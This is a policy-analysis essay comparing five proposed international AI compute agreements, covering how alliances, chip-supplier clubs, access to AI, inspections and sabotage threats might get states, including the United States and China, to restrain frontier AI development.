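An agreement so hard to police would depend heavily on governments wanting to keep it. Security alliances may have made governments want to keep the NPT, but people who propose compute agreements mostly mention alliances in passing. None of five detailed plans published in 2024 and 2025 includes a new promise to defend a country that gives up advanced AI.

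Of the three papers discussed here, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, by the Cambridge researcher Belfield (2024), gives alliances the largest role. It credits "alliance politics" with some of the cooperation on today's chip controls. In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) gives two reasons why the United States could lead an agreement, its alliance system and its AI industry. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) list "security" among the possible rewards for joining but don't explain who would provide it. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence.

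In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang come closest to denying that restraint requires alliances, because they expect threats of sabotage to hold back the strongest states without a long negotiation. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), published at Oxford, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues propose that middle powers build advanced AI together. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a shorter-term proposal for pausing AI training, draws lessons from the NPT's legal commitments and the IAEA's inspections.

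"Alliances" can also mean different things. A protector could promise to defend countries that give up advanced AI, so that they have less to fear from rivals that keep it. It could threaten to abandon an ally that breaks the limit, as the United States did over South Korea's nuclear programme. Or the allied countries that make AI chips could agree to sell them only to countries that accept the rules. That requires the suppliers to cooperate, but nobody has to defend the buyers.

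### What the five plans offer

The table compares the plans from the point of view of a country without frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose systems.

| Plan | What the country gets | Who protects it | If it cheats | What binds the United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | The newest chips; for allies, a share in a joint project | Its existing allies, if any | It can't buy more of the newest chips | The US: regulation that an international agency checks. China: chip controls |
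| O'Keefe | Cheap access to AI, help adapting it, or cash | Its existing allies, if any | Expulsion, and loss of chips and software | The same, unless China joins |
| Scher and colleagues | Supervised use of chips and existing AI | Nobody | Sanctions, then sabotage or attack | Inspectors in each other's data centres |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Nothing new from the deterrence plan | Nobody | Sabotage by any rival that feels threatened | Fear of sabotage |
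| Abecassis and colleagues | A share in a jointly built model | Nobody | The plan sets no limit to break | Nothing |

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would stop members from exporting large quantities of the newest AI chips to any country that an international agency had not found compliant. A country could regain access by following the rules again. Belfield thinks the threat of losing access would work because chips are hard to stockpile. A country that lost its supply would keep its old chips but soon fall behind.

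Belfield also proposes that the United States, its allies and the leading companies train the most advanced models together. One precedent is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies shared the cost and the United States kept the greatest access. The computers would be in the United States and its government would probably make the final decisions, though allies could object or withdraw.

The MIRI draft goes much further. The United States and China would run its executive council, each with a veto. Nobody outside the agreement could buy AI chips, and members would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a monitored building. If sanctions failed to stop a dangerous project, a member could sabotage it, seize its chips or bomb it.

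On one point the draft is almost the reverse of a security guarantee. Members would agree not to treat a justified attack on an AI project as a provocation, and not to retaliate. In return, an attacker could not use the project as an excuse to annex territory or overthrow a government, which is a security assurance at most. Leaving the agreement would also be harder than leaving the NPT, because a country would have to give 12 months' notice instead of three, and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment before leaving.

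### A dependent ally

Japan and South Korea already have American security guarantees, which could cover some attacks that use AI. In 2019 the United States and Japan agreed that a cyberattack could in some circumstances count as an armed attack under their treaty. But a protector also needs the means to respond, as the United States does with its own nuclear arsenal. To protect Japan from a China with superintelligence, the United States would probably need AI of similar quality, so it could not give up advanced AI.

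Such a promise would suit an agreement like the NPT, in which a few states keep what the others give up. It would matter less under the MIRI draft, which would also stop China and the United States from building superintelligence. Japan would then have no superintelligent rival to fear unless someone cheated. So the need for new guarantees depends largely on whether the agreement exempts some members from its limits.

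Japan might not believe a new American promise to defend it. The Belfer Center's *Report of the Task Force on Nuclear Proliferation and U.S. National Security* (2025) described allies as uncertain about American commitments, and the doubts have grown since. An attack by AI might also be hard to trace, which would give a reluctant protector an excuse not to respond.

Washington could instead threaten to withdraw its protection. According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non Proliferation*, after India's 1974 nuclear test allies received protection in return for giving up their nuclear ambitions. Belfield briefly considers whether the United States could use its allies' dependence on that protection to stop them from building AI without American involvement. East Asian allies rely on American help against China, and Belfield doubts that they could replace it themselves or that Britain and France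 would extend their nuclear umbrellas to them.

But an ally that makes parts for AI chips can make threats of its own. In the 1970s, South Korea needed American money and reactor technology, while the United States needed little from South Korea's nuclear industry. Today American AI companies depend on South Korean memory chips, Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese factories. If Washington threatened to abandon South Korea over AI, it would put part of its own chip supply at risk. Belfield thinks allies might use these resources to build a rival AI project, or at least to win a larger role in the American one.

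Abecassis and colleagues describe what such a project might look like. They estimate that in 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute, China 15 per cent and the EU 5 per cent. In their view, other countries must either depend on foreign AI, which the supplier can restrict, or fall behind without it. They estimate that a leading cluster of AI chips will cost about $21 billion by 2028. One middle-sized country would struggle to sustain that alongside continuous research, but a group could manage it. They also note that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

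This is close to France's reasoning that an ally should have its own bomb if it can't rely on its protector. If enough allies agreed, a compute agreement led by the United States would face the AI equivalent of proliferation by allies. But France could build its bomb without American permission, while a European AI project would still need chips that American companies design and a Taiwanese company makes.

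### A rich country without a defence treaty

The United Arab Emirates has money and data centres and hosts American troops, but no treaty obliges the United States to defend it. It also trades heavily with China. Belfield names it and Saudi Arabia as large chip buyers that might resent a limit on compute.

A promise of protection against other countries' AI would probably do little to persuade the Emirates to join a compute agreement, because its government wants AI largely for income and influence, which a guarantee doesn't provide. The United States has no defense treaty with the Emirates that it could threaten to end, although it could withdraw troops or stop selling arms. It has more direct leverage through chips, which the Emirates can't make. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, examined several agreements the Trump administration signed in May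 2025 that opened the way for Gulf states to buy advanced AI chips.

That hold weakens if China can supply good chips too. The Emirates could then seek better terms from each supplier by threatening to buy from the other, as buyers of nuclear reactors once did. An agreement that included China would prevent this. The MIRI Technical Governance Team relies on China's inclusion in its proposal, arguing that most countries with many advanced chips depend on trade with the United States, China or both. The proposed agreement would offer these countries access to members' computers, and threaten sanctions and import bans on their AI services if they stayed out. Trade would therefore provide most of the incentive that alliances provided for the NPT.

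The United States and China would need these countries to join. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but nobody else did, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

Hosting data centres may also create a new demand for protection. Under Hendrycks and colleagues' plan, a rival that feared an American AI project might attack the computers running it. If those computers were in Abu Dhabi, the Emirates would have good reason to ask for air defences and a firmer American defence commitment.

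### Whether chip suppliers have to be allies

The clearest role for alliances is among the countries that make chips. According to O'Keefe, the United States and its democratic allies hold more than 90 per cent of this narrow supply chain by value. A few governments could therefore enforce a limit on most of the world if they kept cooperating.

Supplier countries lose sales when they restrict exports together. The Netherlands loses business when it stops ASML from selling chipmaking machines to China, and it might refuse to do so if it did not also value its relationship with Washington. O'Keefe's model for this cooperation is the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, through which the United States and its allies kept sensitive goods from communist countries during the Cold War.

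Suppliers can cooperate without being allies. The Soviet Union helped found the Nuclear Suppliers Group because it also wanted to limit the spread of the bomb. Taiwan no longer has a defence treaty with the United States, but it cooperates on chip controls partly because it depends on the United States and hopes for its help against China.

China is a bigger problem for an allied club. Belfield says the suppliers joined the present controls partly because they share a concern about Chinese capabilities. The club is therefore held together partly by fear of the country whose cooperation a compute agreement needs most. Belfield thinks an international AI agency would probably start without China, though the chip agreement would at least give China a way to regain access. O'Keefe leaves open whether non-democracies could join.

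If China stays out, the club can slow it down but can't verify how it uses the chips it makes itself. If China joins, the suppliers need a reason to cooperate other than opposing it. Scher and colleagues suggest that a shared fear of superintelligence could be that reason. Taiwan's participation would be awkward because China claims it as its territory. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's position under the NPT, where it accepts IAEA inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the agency.

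### Whether access to AI can replace protection

The chip club would reward compliance with access to AI, and it could also take that access away. This adds a cost to cheating, much as the threat to end an alliance did. If a state gets a share s of AI's economic value E by complying, and loses it if caught, it cheats when

V(1 − a) + E(1 − s) > C + dS + dsE

With the earlier numbers (V(1 − a) = 40, E = 80, d = 0.5 and C + dS = 50), the threat of a cut-off lowers the share needed for compliance from 87.5 per cent to about 58 per cent.

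Now suppose the state is offered 70 per cent of the benefits, but sees a one in four chance that the supplier will cut it off even if it complies. Its expected share falls to 52.5 per cent, so it cheats. An unreliable supplier weakens the offer in two ways, because the state expects less from complying and has less to lose if caught.

Access also does less to discourage cheating by a state with a dangerous enemy and no protector. If a is zero, the security gain rises from 40 to 100. Even if the state receives all the economic benefits, cheating is worth 100 and carries an expected loss of only 90. Shared AI could help to close this gap if it also improved the state's defences, for example by finding weaknesses in its computer networks. But a government would take a large risk by relying on defences that stopped working whenever it quarrelled with the supplier.

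The form of access matters too, because what reassures the recipient may worry the supplier.

| Form of access | How soon the supplier can end it | What the recipient keeps if it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a model over the internet | At once | Nothing |
| Chips on the recipient's soil | Gradually, as they age, unless they have a remote off switch | The chips |
| A copy of the model | Never | The model |

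O'Keefe wants benefits that strengthen poorer countries without letting them break the agreement and keep the chips and models. That will be hard to achieve, because a benefit can't be used to enforce the agreement if nobody can take it back.

A defence treaty with the United States doesn't secure access to American AI chips, and the terms of access can change with each administration, so other countries have reason to be cautious. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that let 18 allies and partners buy AI chips fairly freely but capped sales to most others, including Poland, a NATO ally. The Trump administration cancelled the rule in May, days before its main requirements were due to take effect. The rule of November 2026 requires licences for chips going to Thailand and Brazil, although both have collective defence treaties with the United States.

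An agreement could make access more dependable by taking some decisions away from the supplier. The IAEA owns a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for countries whose normal supply is interrupted. An international body could similarly hold AI chips in several countries and allow a cut-off only after inspectors had found a violation. But it would have to keep buying new chips, and it would need permission from the United States to do so.

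The leading states could also promise not to use AI against the others. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes "sovereignty guarantees", under which the leading states would not deploy powerful new non-nuclear weapons that threatened other countries. These security assurances would improve on Ukraine's if devices attached to chips could help verify that the leaders were keeping them. But the same paper points out that a promise limited to foreseeable weapons would let the leaders keep advancing. By the time someone invented an unforeseen weapon, the other countries might be too far behind to object.

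### What could restrain the United States and China

No protector can restrain the United States or China. Each has nuclear weapons and can defend itself without an ally, so neither has to fear abandonment as South Korea did. It also would not be enough for them to police smaller states together, as the Cold War superpowers did.

Fear of the technology could give them a reason to. Suppose two countries are deciding whether to race to superintelligence. If the winner keeps control of its AI, it gains 10 and the other country loses 10. If the winner loses control, which happens with probability p, each country loses 100. If both race, they are equally likely to win, and if both halt, neither gains or loses anything. The table shows one country's expected result. It assumes that p is the same whether one country races or both do.

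| Chance of losing control (p) | It races alone | It halts and the other races | Both race | Both halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +4.5 | −14.5 | −5 | 0 |
| 20% | −12 | −28 | −20 | 0 |

At 5 per cent, each country does better by racing no matter what the other does, though both would be better off if both halted. At 20 per cent, each prefers to halt if the other also halts. The threshold is one in eleven, or about 9 per cent.

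Above that point, nobody has to force either country to halt, but each has to trust that the other is halting. It should halt if its confidence in this is greater than

(1 − p) / 10p

which is 90 per cent if p is 10 per cent, and 40 per cent if p is 20 per cent. The more both governments fear the technology, the less perfect their inspections have to be.

Fear of losing the race makes a halt less likely. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind a rival. If winning and losing the race were worth 50 instead of 10, the two countries would prefer a mutual halt to racing alone only if p were above 33 per cent. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 per cent, but the decision depends on what the leaders themselves believe. In 2025 Scher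 and colleagues judged that neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

Their draft tries to provide the trust through inspection. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be present to approve any medium-sized training run, and each country would run its own checks using everything the inspectors found. Inspection is weakest at undeclared sites, because a surprise inspection needs the consent of the whole executive council, so either country could veto an inspection of itself. The other country would then have to rely on its spies and decide whether the evidence justified sanctions or sabotage.

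Hendrycks and colleagues expect a state that feels threatened by a rival's AI project to spy first, then secretly spoil the training or attack the data centre's cooling and power, and bomb the data centre only if that fails. Burying a data centre would give limited protection and could make construction take three to five times as long. In the example with a 5 per cent risk, if sabotage would leave the racing country with a loss of 5, racing alone would not be worthwhile once the chance of successful sabotage rose above about 47 per cent.

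The threat of attack can also help inspectors get in, because a country can avoid an attack on its data centres by showing that they are harmless. But the threat works only if rivals can find the dangerous projects. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests early agreements against secret or protected sites, such as a ban on data centres in bunkers or submarines. Hendrycks and colleagues also want formal understandings. They cite the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other, though the United States left that treaty in 2002.

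Sabotage has dangers that inspection doesn't. A country might mistake an ordinary fault for an attack, or an attack on a data centre for the start of a war. A successful strike could also come too late, since destroying the computers would not destroy copies of a model stored elsewhere. The two plans overlap, though. Scher and colleagues keep force as a last resort because inspections may fail, and Hendrycks and colleagues want inspections because a government that has to guess may attack the wrong data centre.
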